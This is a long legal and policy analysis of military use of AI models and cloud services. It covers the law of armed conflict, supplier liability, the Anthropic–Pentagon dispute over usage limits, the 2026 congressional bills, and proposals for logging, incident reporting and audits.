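| Civil liability | Companies and individuals | Damages |
| Export controls | Companies and individuals | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export |
| UN Guiding Principles | Nobody is legally bound, but the UN expects companies to comply | Criticism, lost investors and customers |
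| EU AI Act | Companies active in the EU, except for purely military systems | Fines over civilian products |

### What an army must check before it attacks

An army may attack only military objectives and people taking part in the fighting, a rule known as distinction. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions also requires an army to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules. But customary law binds them to similar ones, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

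If a language model ranks a building first on a list of suspected command posts, the commander still needs good grounds to believe that the enemy's military uses it. The prevailing view is that the commander must treat the building as civilian if there is doubt. The commander also has to weigh the likely deaths nearby against the value of destroying the post, and look at a recent image if feasible.

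The army cannot pass these duties to its supplier. A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, because legality depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. But an army that knew its model often misclassified clinics as command posts, and had nobody check its output, could hardly claim to have taken feasible precautions.

### Does a language model need a weapons review?

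Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define these terms, and states disagree about whether the terms include software that only advises an officer. The United States is not bound by the article, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

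Software that ranks targets can affect who dies more than a new type of rifle does, and Klonowska has argued in earlier work that some decision-support systems need a weapons review for this reason. The arguments against reviewing a language model are that it does not injure anyone by itself, that armies do not conduct weapons reviews of maps or spreadsheets, and that a reviewer cannot foresee everything staff might ask a general-purpose model to do.

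The second view is more convincing for a model built into a targeting system, because that system is part of how the army attacks. A model that only summarises supply reports would not need a review. For a targeting system, the lawyers should examine the model, the database and the time officers have to check an answer together. They could test, for example, how often the system labels a clinic as a command post when the database is five years out of date.

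A new model can make different mistakes from the one it replaces, so it may need another review. That will be difficult if the Pentagon installs models within 30 days of their public release, as Hegseth wants. The state has the duty to review, and the supplier has to provide its test results only if a contract or national law requires it.

### When employees lose protection

A supplier's employees lose their civilian protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers an act direct participation only if it meets three conditions, but not every state accepts this interpretation.

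The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly or be an integral part of a military operation that does. It must also be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

An engineer who trains a model in California does not meet these three conditions just because an army later uses the model. Greipl and colleagues compare the makers of cyber tools to munitions workers, who keep their civilian protection. An OpenAI engineer who repairs a login page at a combatant command probably keeps it too. But the same engineer might meet all three conditions by using a model to extract the exact coordinates for a strike planned that evening.

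Defensive work can also count as direct participation in hostilities. Sharing information about a cyberattack might qualify if the aim is to protect a military network, but not if it is to protect a hospital. Staff who defend a power company may not know whether the attacker is a criminal or an army.

An employee who takes part in the fighting regains protection from attack when that participation ends, and in case of doubt the enemy must presume that she is protected. This presumption offers limited help to an engineer inside a military headquarters, because a lawful attack on the building could still kill her. If the enemy captures her after she has taken part in the fighting, she also lacks soldiers' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war.

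### When a data centre becomes a target

Amazon's service reports confirm the strikes in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, AWS (2026) reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The next day it attributed the damage to drones, which had directly hit two sites in the Emirates. Another drone had struck close to a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS did not name the attacker, but Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had launched the attacks.

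AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes badly damaged two of the three zones in the Emirates, and storage failures spread across the region. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of those zones. The evidence for a later disruption in Bahrain is weaker. Reuters reported it in March, but Amazon did not list it as a new event on its status page, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

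These buildings were military objectives only if they contributed effectively to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to meet this test, because the building itself must serve the military or be about to do so.

Iran gave two explanations for attacking the data centres. State television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. That aim cannot justify the attacks, since an attacker must establish a target's military role before striking it. According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Such use could make the centres lawful targets, but no public evidence supports the claim. The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises,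 although officials can authorise exceptions.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* offers another motive, which is that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by harming America's Gulf allies. Economic damage alone does not count as a military advantage. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) say the strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious because outsiders do not know who was using the servers. Their caution is reasonable, but Iran needed that information before it attacked and has not published any of it.

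The same rules apply to the other side. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

Lawyers disagree about how much an attacker gains by destroying a data centre that has backups. Greipl and colleagues point out that if data traffic can immediately take another route, an attacker may struggle to show a definite advantage from destroying one site. Klonowska and Schmitt think that hitting a centre with military data usually brings such an advantage even if copies exist elsewhere, but that the advantage is smaller and so justifies less harm to civilians.

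The United States and Israel disagree with the ICRC about buildings that hold both military and civilian servers. They treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the ICRC would count it. If the Pentagon had been running operations from the data centres in the Emirates, the American view would have given Iran more freedom to attack them than the ICRC's. Under both views, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths if a hospital loses its records, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working.

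This is also the legal basis for Russia's threat against satellites that serve Ukraine. A satellite that carries video for attack drones may contribute effectively to military action, even if a private company owns it. But Starlink has thousands of satellites, so destroying one might bring no definite advantage. Russia would also have to consider the harm to civilians, and "retaliation" does not justify attacking a civilian object.

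Rodenhäuser and colleagues recommend separating military from civilian computing, which costs money and which a company may have to arrange before a war starts. States have their own duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks where feasible. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon makes portable data centres for the Pentagon. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) warned that an army's decision to share commercial infrastructure with civilians could itself raise legal concerns.

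The ICRC also advises companies to monitor how customers use their products in war, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. A supplier on a classified network usually cannot follow this advice unless its contract gives it access. When the ICRC published *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* in July 2026, more guidance for states, based on consultations with over 100 states and other participants, was still forthcoming.

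### When supplying an army becomes complicity

A person can be guilty of a war crime by helping someone else commit it. Courts disagree about the state of mind this requires. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who knew their actions would assist a crime and whose help had a substantial effect on it. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

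The difference matters to businesses because they usually sell for profit. An executive who keeps supplying an army for the money, knowing that it uses the product to choose civilians to kill, could be guilty under the knowledge test. Under the purpose test, the executive could argue that the company wanted revenue and did not care about the killings.

The purpose test protects firms that sell ordinary goods, such as fuel or office software, to an army that also commits crimes. It can excuse a supplier that knows exactly what its product does. But the ICC statute separately covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it, so indifference is not a complete defence under the statute.

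National courts have convicted suppliers who knew that buyers would use their goods to commit crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners. The Netherlands imprisoned the trader Frans van Anraat for selling chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq, which turned them into mustard gas. In a case against the cement maker Lafarge, France's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the perpetrators' aims.

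These cases involved cash, cement or chemicals, and the link between a language model and a killing is harder to prove. A prosecutor would first have to prove that a crime occurred. An honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so a supplier cannot be complicit in it. The prosecutor would then have to show that the model contributed to the crime and that somebody at the company knew enough to be liable. Secrecy may protect executives by keeping them from knowing, although many legal systems treat a deliberate refusal to find out as knowledge.

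The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and its jurisdiction depends mostly on where the crime took place. It claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza and Ukraine. It cannot try anyone over American strikes in Iran unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case.

### Suing a supplier in American courts

For decades, foreign victims of human rights abuses used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, to sue companies in American courts. In 2011, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement sued the network equipment maker Cisco, alleging that it had developed surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them.

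The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the plaintiffs' case in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026. Six justices held that courts may not create new grounds for lawsuits over violations of international law, so there is no liability for helping someone commit them. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover those who only assist a torturer. It therefore did not have to decide whether liability for assistance requires purpose or only knowledge.

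In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues criticises the ruling and notes that the Court could have sent the case back for judges to examine the evidence against Cisco. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported the company, stresses that the government had permitted the sales. Congress can still create a right to sue in such cases.

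Military contractors quickly relied on the Cisco ruling. CACI (2026) cited it in July while appealing a jury's order to pay $42 million to three former detainees. The company had supplied interrogators at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison.

Victims can still try to sue under ordinary state law for negligence or a defective product, and an April ruling made this easier. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. A lower court blocked the suit because it arose from combat. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let it proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

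Three justices dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone. They feared that a trial would lead a jury to judge military decisions. That concern would be stronger in a lawsuit about an air strike, because the officers who chose the target would be central witnesses.

A supplier can still use the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court established in 1988 in a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. The defence protects a supplier of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. It generally does not cover standard products.

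A general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys as is looks like a standard product. A supplier would be better protected if it built the model to detailed military instructions. For example, if the government demanded a lower refusal rate, the supplier could argue that the government had chosen the resulting danger, provided the supplier had warned of it. This warning requirement gives companies a good reason to disclose known faults.

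Even so, an Iranian family suing over a strike would probably lose. The family would have to prove, without access to secret records, that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The supplier would reply that the military made the decision to strike, and the Court's reasoning in *Hencely* does not rule out that defence.

### Export controls

Suppliers need government permission for some foreign sales. In the United States, the State Department controls exports of weapons and military services, and the Commerce Department controls exports of goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Software designed for military targeting usually faces stricter rules than a chatbot the public can buy. Teaching a foreign army to use controlled military software can require permission even if no software crosses a border.

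These rules matter more for sales to Israel or Ukraine than for sales to the Pentagon. A licence makes the export legal but does not prove that the buyer will use the product lawfully. It also may not protect the seller from a lawsuit or prosecution in another country.

### What the UN expects

Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm connected to its business and respond according to its involvement. A company that causes harm should stop and help repair the damage. One that contributes to harm done by a customer should end its contribution, press the customer to change and help repair the damage. If a company's product is only linked to the harm, the company should still use its influence to try to stop the harm, and consider ending the business relationship if that fails.

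The UN expects companies to carry out heightened due diligence in a war. A company should study the conflict, including who is fighting and how its product could change the fighting. It should also talk to affected people and plan how to leave without making things worse. Google did some of this when it hired a consultancy before signing the Nimbus contract, but it signed without the main protections the consultancy had recommended.

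No court enforces the Guiding Principles directly. Some European countries have made parts of them law, and the EU adopted a due diligence directive for very large companies in 2024. But the directive mostly covers a company's suppliers and distributors, so it would not normally make a cloud company responsible for what an army does with the company's servers.

In a report presented in July 2025, Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, accused companies of profiting from occupation and genocide. She found that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. She also saw reasonable grounds to believe that Palantir had supplied the military with software for automated battlefield decisions. She called on companies to end such business and on prosecutors to investigate executives.

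Albanese says fewer than half of the companies she contacted replied. Microsoft had already said in May that it had found no evidence of harm. Google says Nimbus is not for sensitive military work, and Palantir denies any part in Lavender or the Gospel. The Washington Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff the UN was "transparently antisemitic". Israel called the report legally groundless, and the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese that month.

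The special rapporteur is an independent expert who can't compel companies to hand over documents, and much of her evidence on technology came from the press. Microsoft's second review later supported part of the reporting on surveillance. It did not establish that the company was complicit in genocide, a much more serious accusation that requires proof of a crime and of what executives knew.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

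The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety rules for AI but excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Governments insisted that national security was their responsibility and argued that the law of armed conflict suited military AI better than consumer rules did.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on the purpose a system is used for, so if an army gives its targeting software to the border police, the Act can apply to the new use. A developer that also sells its general-purpose model to European businesses still has to meet the Act's requirements for that model, such as documentation. But the Act would probably not require the developer to report a fatal error in a purely military system.

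### If a model may have contributed to an unlawful strike

In a hypothetical case, an American supplier reads in a newspaper that its model helped an army select a clinic as a target, and that 30 patients died. The journalists call the strike unlawful. The model runs on the army's classified network, and the contract allows any lawful use.

The supplier must keep its emails and test results if it expects a lawsuit or an official investigation. It must answer valid court orders, protect classified information and avoid misleading investors. It must also keep to its contract unless the contract or the law lets it stop. (American contractors have a duty to report certain crimes such as fraud and bribery, but it does not cover unlawful strikes.)

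No general rule obliges the company to investigate the newspaper's claim. But executives who learn that commanders are deliberately attacking civilians, and keep providing the model for that purpose, could face prosecution. Ignoring clear warnings could also count against them. If the attack on the clinic was an honest mistake, the army may still have broken its duty to take precautions, but there is probably no war crime for the supplier to be complicit in.

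Under the Guiding Principles, the supplier should do much more. It should ask the army for the prompts and answers, and have employees with security clearances examine them. Its engineers should test whether the model makes the same error with similar records. If they find a fault, the supplier should warn the army at once and ask it to stop using the model for targeting until the engineers have fixed the fault. The warning could save lives, and would also help the supplier if it later relied on the contractor defence.

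What the supplier should do next depends on what it finds. If it knew about the fault and hid it, the supplier contributed to the deaths and should help compensate the families. If the army relied on an old map and the model only copied the entry, the supplier is linked to the harm but probably did not contribute to it. It should still press for better checks. If the army refuses to share anything, the supplier should consider declining to renew the contract.

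The company may ignore questions from journalists, the UN rapporteur and the ICRC. It does not have to judge whether the strike was proportionate or carry out the state's weapons review. It owes the families nothing unless a court rules against it or it agrees to a settlement. It can renew the contract the next day as long as its executives neither know of a crime nor deliberately avoid finding out about one.

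## Who should set the limits on military use?

Existing law leaves suppliers and armies to settle most limits between themselves, and people disagree about whether it should. The Pentagon says that elected officials should decide and that suppliers should either sell or decline. Anthropic says a supplier may also refuse uses for which its product is unreliable or dangerous. Some scholars want legislatures to write the rules, and some employees would rather their companies did not supply such systems at all.

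### Elected officials and the charge of a veto

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that the terms of war should come from "those most accountable to the American people", not from companies seeking profit. In its court brief, AFPI added that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This argument holds even if Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons, because another company could use the same power for worse reasons, and commanders who rely on several suppliers could face different rules from each.

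President Trump made much of this position official policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the policy as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit government use. The wording is arguably narrower, because a written restriction does not let a company prevent use if it has no technical means of enforcing the restriction.

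A contract limit that the government knew about and accepted does not by itself give a company a veto, meaning the power to stop a decision that someone else has the authority to make. Industry trade associations point out that for more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and that such purchases traditionally use commercial terms. In their view, Anthropic's usage policy was an ordinary part of a purchase that Congress had encouraged.

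A supplier's limit on military use can work like a veto if the military has no other supplier, or if the supplier can interpret the limit during an operation and enforce it itself. SpaceX had both kinds of power over Ukraine. Anthropic had only the first, and the Pentagon has since reduced it by bringing in several suppliers.

Accountability to voters is also a better argument for rules made by Congress than for rules made by an unelected defense secretary. But this accountability does not help the people most likely to die because of a bad target list. Iranians cannot vote in American elections, and Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli ones.

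### When "lawful" is not a clear answer

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department has "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Newswav). If that is true, Anthropic's bans on these two uses would have restricted the military very little. A government may still reject a limit it expects to respect, for example because it does not want to argue with a supplier about borderline cases.

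Lawyers do not agree on which cases are lawful. For *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two specialists who both worry about surveillance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, but says neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed the issue. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations says agencies can buy such data from brokers, combine it and analyse it "all within a purely lawful framework".

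Toh explains that brokers do not separate Americans' records from foreigners', and that spying on a legitimate target abroad also collects Americans' messages. If an officer runs a model over all of this data, the model analyses Americans too, even if nobody intends it. Thayer could fairly reply that Congress, not Anthropic, should fill this gap in the law. But until Congress or a court does, an "any lawful use" clause lets the customer decide whether to use a model this way.

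### What a supplier knows about its product

A company that may refuse a sale can reasonably sell with limits on use instead, and its knowledge of how its model fails is another reason to let it set those limits. The trade associations support this position only in part, since their brief defends commercial terms in general and not Anthropic's two bans. They warn that if officials can respond to a contract dispute with a security designation, companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk.

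Anyone who argues for limiting military AI because it is unreliable should say what test would show that it is reliable enough. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, includes such a test. It would let the defense secretary waive its limits on an autonomous weapon if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it specified the error rate and test it would accept.

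Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mainly about values, and knowing how a model works gives its engineers no special authority on those. Its ban on using Claude for surveillance is also hard to make effective. Duffy asked what would happen if Claude became the preferred software of commercial data brokers, or ran most of the country's number-plate readers. The government could then buy the results without itself using Claude for surveillance. She thinks companies that object should campaign for stronger privacy law, even though this could restrict the data they use to build their own systems.

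A supplier that refuses must also consider who will replace it. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The Pentagon now uses xAI's models, among others. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military but did not clearly reduce what the military could do, and it may have made targeting worse if the new models make more mistakes.

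The refusal did help bring the issue before Congress. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on military AI in June and linked it to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" companies that insisted on safeguards, according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). The fear that a less careful company will step in is a reason to think before refusing, but a company that always gave in to that fear could justify selling anything.

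### Rules from a legislature

Rosen objects that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in private and without congressional oversight. She also notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has long worried American allies. Tillipman adds that the administration is also removing many general purchasing rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates.

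A statute would apply to every supplier, including the least careful one, and a new defense secretary could not revise it. It would also settle the veto question, because the limit would come from elected lawmakers. But an American law about the Pentagon would not govern how Israel uses Amazon's cloud or how Ukraine uses Starlink. Those cases would need export conditions or laws in the countries concerned.

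Legislators also have to define what they are restricting. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security warns that different groups use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. Congress has also been slow to legislate. Slotkin told nominees for Pentagon posts that they had "really no law" to guide them, and blamed both parties. Toh says last year's defence act did require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its safeguards for developing autonomous weapons, but calls that requirement the bare minimum.

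### Declining to supply at all

Most campaigners address governments. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks, and other organisations want international regulation or a ban. In April, Google employees raised a similar concern with a supplier when they asked their own company to refuse all classified work. Their best argument is that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so refusing the work is the only limit it can be sure of keeping.

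If a company refuses military work, the military may still get the technology from another supplier, as Google learned when Palantir took over Maven. An engineer who does not want to help kill people can accept that because she is concerned with her own conduct, but a company that refuses in order to reduce the number of deaths needs a reason to think that refusing will do so.

A refusal to serve any army would also have hurt Ukraine in 2022, when its soldiers relied on Starlink to communicate. The Google employees' narrower demand would have avoided some of that harm, since much of what Ukraine needed was not classified. But it would still keep a company out of classified work on air defence, even though many people who dislike autonomous weapons would support that work.

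### Another government or another war

One reason not to leave the most important limits to whoever runs a company or a department in a given year is that people may trust one leader with that discretion but not another. Someone who admires Anthropic for resisting Hegseth might not want Elon Musk to have the same discretion over Ukraine's communications, and someone who trusts the current president with "any lawful use" might not trust a successor they opposed.

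Limits on speed should also depend on the kind of war. Delay can be fatal to an army defending its own cities, whereas an army that chose when to attack can usually take more time to check fixed targets. A single rule about speed would suit one of them badly. The protection of civilians should not vary from war to war, so the law should set it. Lawmakers need current evidence from developers and testers to judge whether a particular model is good enough for a task, because that can change with each new version.

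### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), matters most because the Senate Armed Services Committee used much of it in its draft of the annual defence bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) a few days earlier. A bipartisan House bill followed in July, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026).

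| Bill | Main rule on lethal force | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No autonomous killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | One-year waivers if the weapon errs no more often than trained people |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A senior official must approve AI that supports lethal targeting, after tests and legal review | In extraordinary circumstances, Congress may learn of it up to 48 hours after first use |
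| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Reviews before development and before use; operators must be able to switch a system off | An updated legal review may wait more than a year during a conflict |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs) | Human oversight or approval; for five years, commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source | Missile defence |

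None of these is identical to Anthropic's ban. The Coons-Reed bill would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), the sponsors say oversight makes adoption sustainable and is "not a brake" on it.

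The bills differ more on surveillance. Slotkin's bill would bar an analyst from using purchased location data to identify protesters, because it requires an individual legal basis for monitoring people in the United States "regardless of the origin of the data used". The Coons-Reed bill requires a warrant but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A government lawyer who considers the purchase lawful could argue that the exemption applies. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would deny funding for AI surveillance that a police officer would need a warrant to conduct. This raises the same dispute about purchased data.

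Targeting software that only advises an officer could also escape close scrutiny. The Coons-Reed bill ranks the risk of such software mainly by the harm a failure would do to data, privacy or the department's mission, and its definitions of those ranks do not mention civilian deaths. A review would remain valid for three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If officials counted each new version of a language model as one, they could replace the model every month without another review. Gillibrand's bill is better here because it explicitly covers software that recommends targets.

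The House bill's requirement for a second, non-AI source would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab only if that source was up to date, and an old database entry also counts as a non-AI source. Requiring a recent image would address the error more directly. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in a little over eight hours. That delay is significant but tolerable for fixed targets such as buildings.

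Both chambers would have to agree on a text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. The Senate committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly of Arizona added a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, then voted against the whole bill over its cost and the Iran war. Slotkin saw the AI limits in the committee's base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

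The House's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The full House had passed it by mid-October, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. If Congress leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, the department will largely decide what its own legal duty means.

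### Logs for an independent inspector

The Senate draft would require weapons systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and Gillibrand's bill would require logs good enough for an investigation. These records could show whether a language model contributed to a strike like the one in Minab. A useful log would contain the officer's question, the documents the software supplied, the model's version and answer, and how long the officer took to decide.

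The Pentagon could order this logging without new legislation, though Palantir or another prime contractor would have to build the system. Logging takes almost no time during an operation. Secrecy is the bigger concern, because a complete record of targets and doubts would be valuable to an enemy spy. The department could reduce the risk by keeping the logs on the classified network and giving a cleared inspector general a copy that commanders cannot alter.

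The inspector also needs independence and a reason to investigate. A president can dismiss an inspector general, so Congress should have access too. A Senate bill described by MeriTalk would create confidential and anonymous channels for staff to report AI misuse. An analyst could use them to direct the inspector to one suspicious request among millions.

### Reports of serious incidents

The Senate draft would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help the Pentagon spot patterns, but developers need the reports too. Anthropic, for example, had received only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

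Gillibrand's definition of an incident includes stolen model weights, corrupted training data and dangerous behaviour not disclosed to the Pentagon. A developer would discover most of these first, but it needs to hear about other events, such as a model repeatedly labelling clinics as command posts.

The Pentagon and the supplier could agree to such reports in a contract, or Congress could require them. To avoid revealing the target, Pentagon staff could change the names and coordinates, confirm that the model still makes the error, and send the altered example to cleared engineers. This would add some work after an operation but would not delay the operation itself.

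Suppliers may not welcome every report, because knowing about a crime can expose their executives to prosecution. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, since otherwise both parties may prefer that the company knows less.

### Agreed ways to suspend a service

Customers and suppliers both have reason to want a procedure for suspending service. Customers risk losing service without warning, as when Ukraine lost satellite connections. For suppliers, ending a whole contract is drastic and may be impossible in a war.

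Under the June memorandum, a Pentagon supplier probably cannot have a unilateral right to switch off a system. The parties could instead agree that the supplier reports a dangerous fault or a disputed use to a senior official outside the unit concerned. The official would have, for example, a day to continue, restrict or stop the use, and would have to give written reasons. The supplier would promise to leave the system unchanged until the official decides.

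The harm from suspending a service would depend on the product. Suspending a model that ranks targets might only delay a strike while officers use another model, but cutting a drone's connection in flight could lose the drone. Satellite contracts should therefore require longer notice and prohibit sudden changes except in a technical emergency. When another government pays for the service, as Poland does for many of Ukraine's terminals, the army that uses it should also be a party to the procedure. The procedure would need little secrecy, since the official and a few employees with security clearance could handle a dispute without publishing it.

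The memorandum also creates a problem for OpenAI's safeguards, because a classifier that blocks a request arguably gives the company the ability to prevent use of the system. The Pentagon could approve the classifier and its updates in advance, but then the classifier would block only what the Pentagon wants blocked.

### Outside audit

An auditor could test the whole targeting process instead of the model alone. The auditor could take 500 old targets whose true use is now known, including clinics, schools and military buildings, and give officers the records available at the time. The results would show how often the software was wrong, how often officers caught the mistake, and whether a shorter deadline made them miss more mistakes. The test would address the lack of a published error rate for Maven's language models and the conflict of interest suppliers have when they forecast their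 own risks.

The Pentagon would have to provide the records and officers, suppliers would have to give auditors access to their models, and the auditors would need clearances. Testing every new version would also slow the Pentagon's plan to install models within 30 days of release, although auditors could reuse most of the test. A short public summary could give error rates without naming targets, but even error rates might help an enemy exploit a weakness, so Congress might have to receive the details in secret.

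The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, which reports problems that the people buying a system may prefer to overlook. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office will have to test more AI systems with far fewer people.
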